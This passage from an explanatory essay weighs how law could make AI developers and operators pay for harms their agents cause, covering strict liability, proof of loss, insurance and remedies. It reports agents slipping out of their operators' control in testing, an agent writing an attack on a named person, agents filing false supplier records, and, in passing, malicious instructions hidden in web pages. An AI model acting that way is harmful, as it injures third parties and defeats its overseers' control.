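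The complaint also suggests how hard it would be for a private person to collect evidence. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with published material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI describes its efforts as extensive and transparent. If a state struggles to get the details even with subpoena powers, a joinery firm is unlikely to do better.

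### Strict liability or fault

Under a *fault* rule, an operator pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, it pays for the harm its agent causes even if it was careful. Claimants often argue both. Florida's suit over ChatGPT, for example, combines negligence and strict liability with several other claims (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

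American lawmakers have proposed several ways to hold AI developers or operators liable. According to Vogel's article, Senators Hawley and Murphy would extend federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage, so a claimant or prosecutor would have to show more than ordinary carelessness. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* adds that the suits would be for damages.

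The SAFE AI Act appears to go furthest. Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions civil penalties and freedom for states to adopt stronger protections. A discussion draft, available by 4 December, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If so, even a careful developer could have to pay. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and Congress has not passed any of these proposals.

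The best economic argument for strict liability is that it affects how much people use agents, as well as how carefully they use them. Suppose a shop takes every reasonable precaution, and each sales email its agent sends earns €0.05 but causes strangers an average of €0.08 in wasted time and confusion. Under a fault rule, the shop owes nothing, so it can send 100,000 emails and gain €5,000 while strangers lose €8,000. Under strict liability, it would have to compensate them and would lose €3,000 overall, so it would stop.

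Strict liability also spares strangers from proving what went wrong inside somebody else's system. Vogel describes a simulated crisis in which executives found that their mock company's audit trails were not detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent had done. Under a fault rule, such poor records could protect the operator.

Supporters of a fault rule can also make an economic argument against strict liability. Suppose a hobbyist's agent fixes bugs in free software, saving other people €10,000 but causing €1,000 of harm despite sensible precautions. The hobbyist earns nothing from the repairs but would have to pay for all the harm, so strict liability would end a project with a net benefit of €9,000. It could also make an operator pay for harm caused by a third party, such as someone who hides a malicious instruction in a web page.

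In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that states may not impose defamation liability without fault, at least where private individuals sue the media over matters of public concern. A law that made developers strictly liable for every false post by an agent would therefore probably face a First Amendment challenge.

The arguments support different rules for different harms. Strict liability makes the most sense when an agent breaks into a system or takes money, since the outsider gets no benefit and the harm is comparatively easy to measure. For false statements, a fault rule could work if the operator had to produce its logs and prove it had taken care. An operator without usable logs would then lose the case, which is fairer than making Lind bear the consequences of the operator's poor record-keeping.

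### Whether the operator or the developer should answer

The furniture shop decided to let its agent report suppliers without checking their names, and could have added a check in an afternoon. The model's developer could not know which joiners the shop dealt with. But if the model often confuses similar names, the developer can fix this for every customer at once, while thousands of shops would each have to discover the problem themselves.

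An outsider harmed by an AI agent usually cannot tell whether the developer or the operator was at fault. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun switched between several companies' models, so if only developers were liable, Shambaugh would have to find out which model wrote the attack on him. He would have to claim against an anonymous hobbyist if only operators were liable. It would be simpler to let the injured person claim from whichever of the two they can find, and let the developer and operator divide the compensation afterwards according to their fault and any indemnities between them.

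Developers have more money than most operators, so claimants who could sue either would pursue the developer even over mistakes that were mainly the operator's. A developer could respond by raising prices or refusing risky customers, which may be desirable in some cases and unfair to small businesses in others. The developer of an open model cannot easily do either, because it may not know who is using the model. Courts could limit the problem by making a developer pay only when a fault in its model or product contributed to the harm.

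In the Hugging Face case the question does not arise, because OpenAI both developed the models and ran the agents.

### Proving what was lost

Customers who avoid a firm rarely explain why. Lind is lucky if the builder's system recorded that the false entry caused the rejection, but it may never hear from the consultant's clients. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, had better evidence than most when it sued Google in 2025. It alleged that Google's AI summaries had falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it, and that customers had cancelled contracts as a result.

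American federal courts may turn away people whom a false record has not yet harmed. *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2021, began with a mix-up much like Lind's. The credit reporting agency compared only first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and criminals, and flagged thousands of innocent people. Sergio Ramirez learned of it when a car dealer refused to sell to him. Of the 8,185 people in the case, the Court allowed damages claims over the false flags only for the 1,853 whose reports had gone to third parties. It held that the others, whose false entries had stayed in internal files, had not suffered a concrete enough injury.

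Delay can also end a claim. In California and England, people normally have one year to sue for defamation, although courts sometimes allow longer. Vogel cites a public record of 59 agent incidents since July 2025, compiled by the security firm Manifold. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and a security control detected only 11 of the 59. The record leaves out incidents nobody has discovered yet, and security failures may surface faster than a false entry in a supplier database. A firm in Lind's position could easily miss the deadline without knowing the year had started.

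### Small losses and insurance

Some harms are too small for any one person to sue over. If an agent sends 20,000 unwanted emails and each takes a minute of somebody's time, worth perhaps €0.50, the total loss is €10,000, but no recipient will hire a lawyer to recover €0.50. A group claim can combine the losses, but finding the 20,000 recipients and processing their payments may cost more than the €10,000 they would share.

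Lawmakers can deal with this by setting a fixed sum for each violation. The American credit reporting law allows $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, even when the person cannot prove a financial loss. At $100 each, the 20,000 emails would cost the operator $2 million, about 200 times the harm if a dollar and a euro are worth about the same. A regulator that can choose a proportionate penalty seems better suited to nuisance on this scale, even though the recipients would get nothing.

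For larger losses, winning in court is of little use if the operator can't pay, and a hobbyist may be unable to pay even a modest judgment. A business is more likely to have liability insurance, and ordinary American policies often cover defamation as part of "personal and advertising injury". But in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for claims arising from generative AI. If a shop's insurer adopts the broadest of these, the shop may have no cover for the record about Lind.

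Insurers have reason to be careful because a fault in a popular model could make thousands of agents send false records in the same week, whereas shop fires rarely happen all at once. Insurers could charge higher premiums and cap payouts instead of excluding the risk completely. They could also encourage precautions by giving discounts to operators that hold risky messages for review.

In the UK, a body funded by motor insurers compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A similar fund for victims of AI agents could have paid Shambaugh something while the operator was unknown. The money would have to come from developers or insured operators, so careful users would be paying for harm caused by anonymous ones. Funds for untraced drivers deal mainly with physical injuries, while an agent fund that accepted claims for lost business or reputation would have to investigate many losses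 that are hard to verify and easy to exaggerate.

### Harms that money does not repair

A payment would cover Lind's lost staircase job if Lind could prove the loss, but it would not persuade the consultant's clients that the firm is reliable. Vogel similarly argues that nobody can take back an intimate disclosure, whereas a mistaken purchase may be refundable. Damages for a leaked diagnosis can help the patient pay for therapy or a move to another town, but her colleagues will still know about the illness.

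Some courts can order remedies besides money. In England, a court that rules for the claimant in a defamation case can order the defendant to publish a summary of the judgment and order whoever runs a website to remove the statement from it. Lind might value a published summary more than the damages, since clients could be shown the summary. But a contested case can take a year or more to reach judgment, and builders will be choosing other joiners in the meantime.
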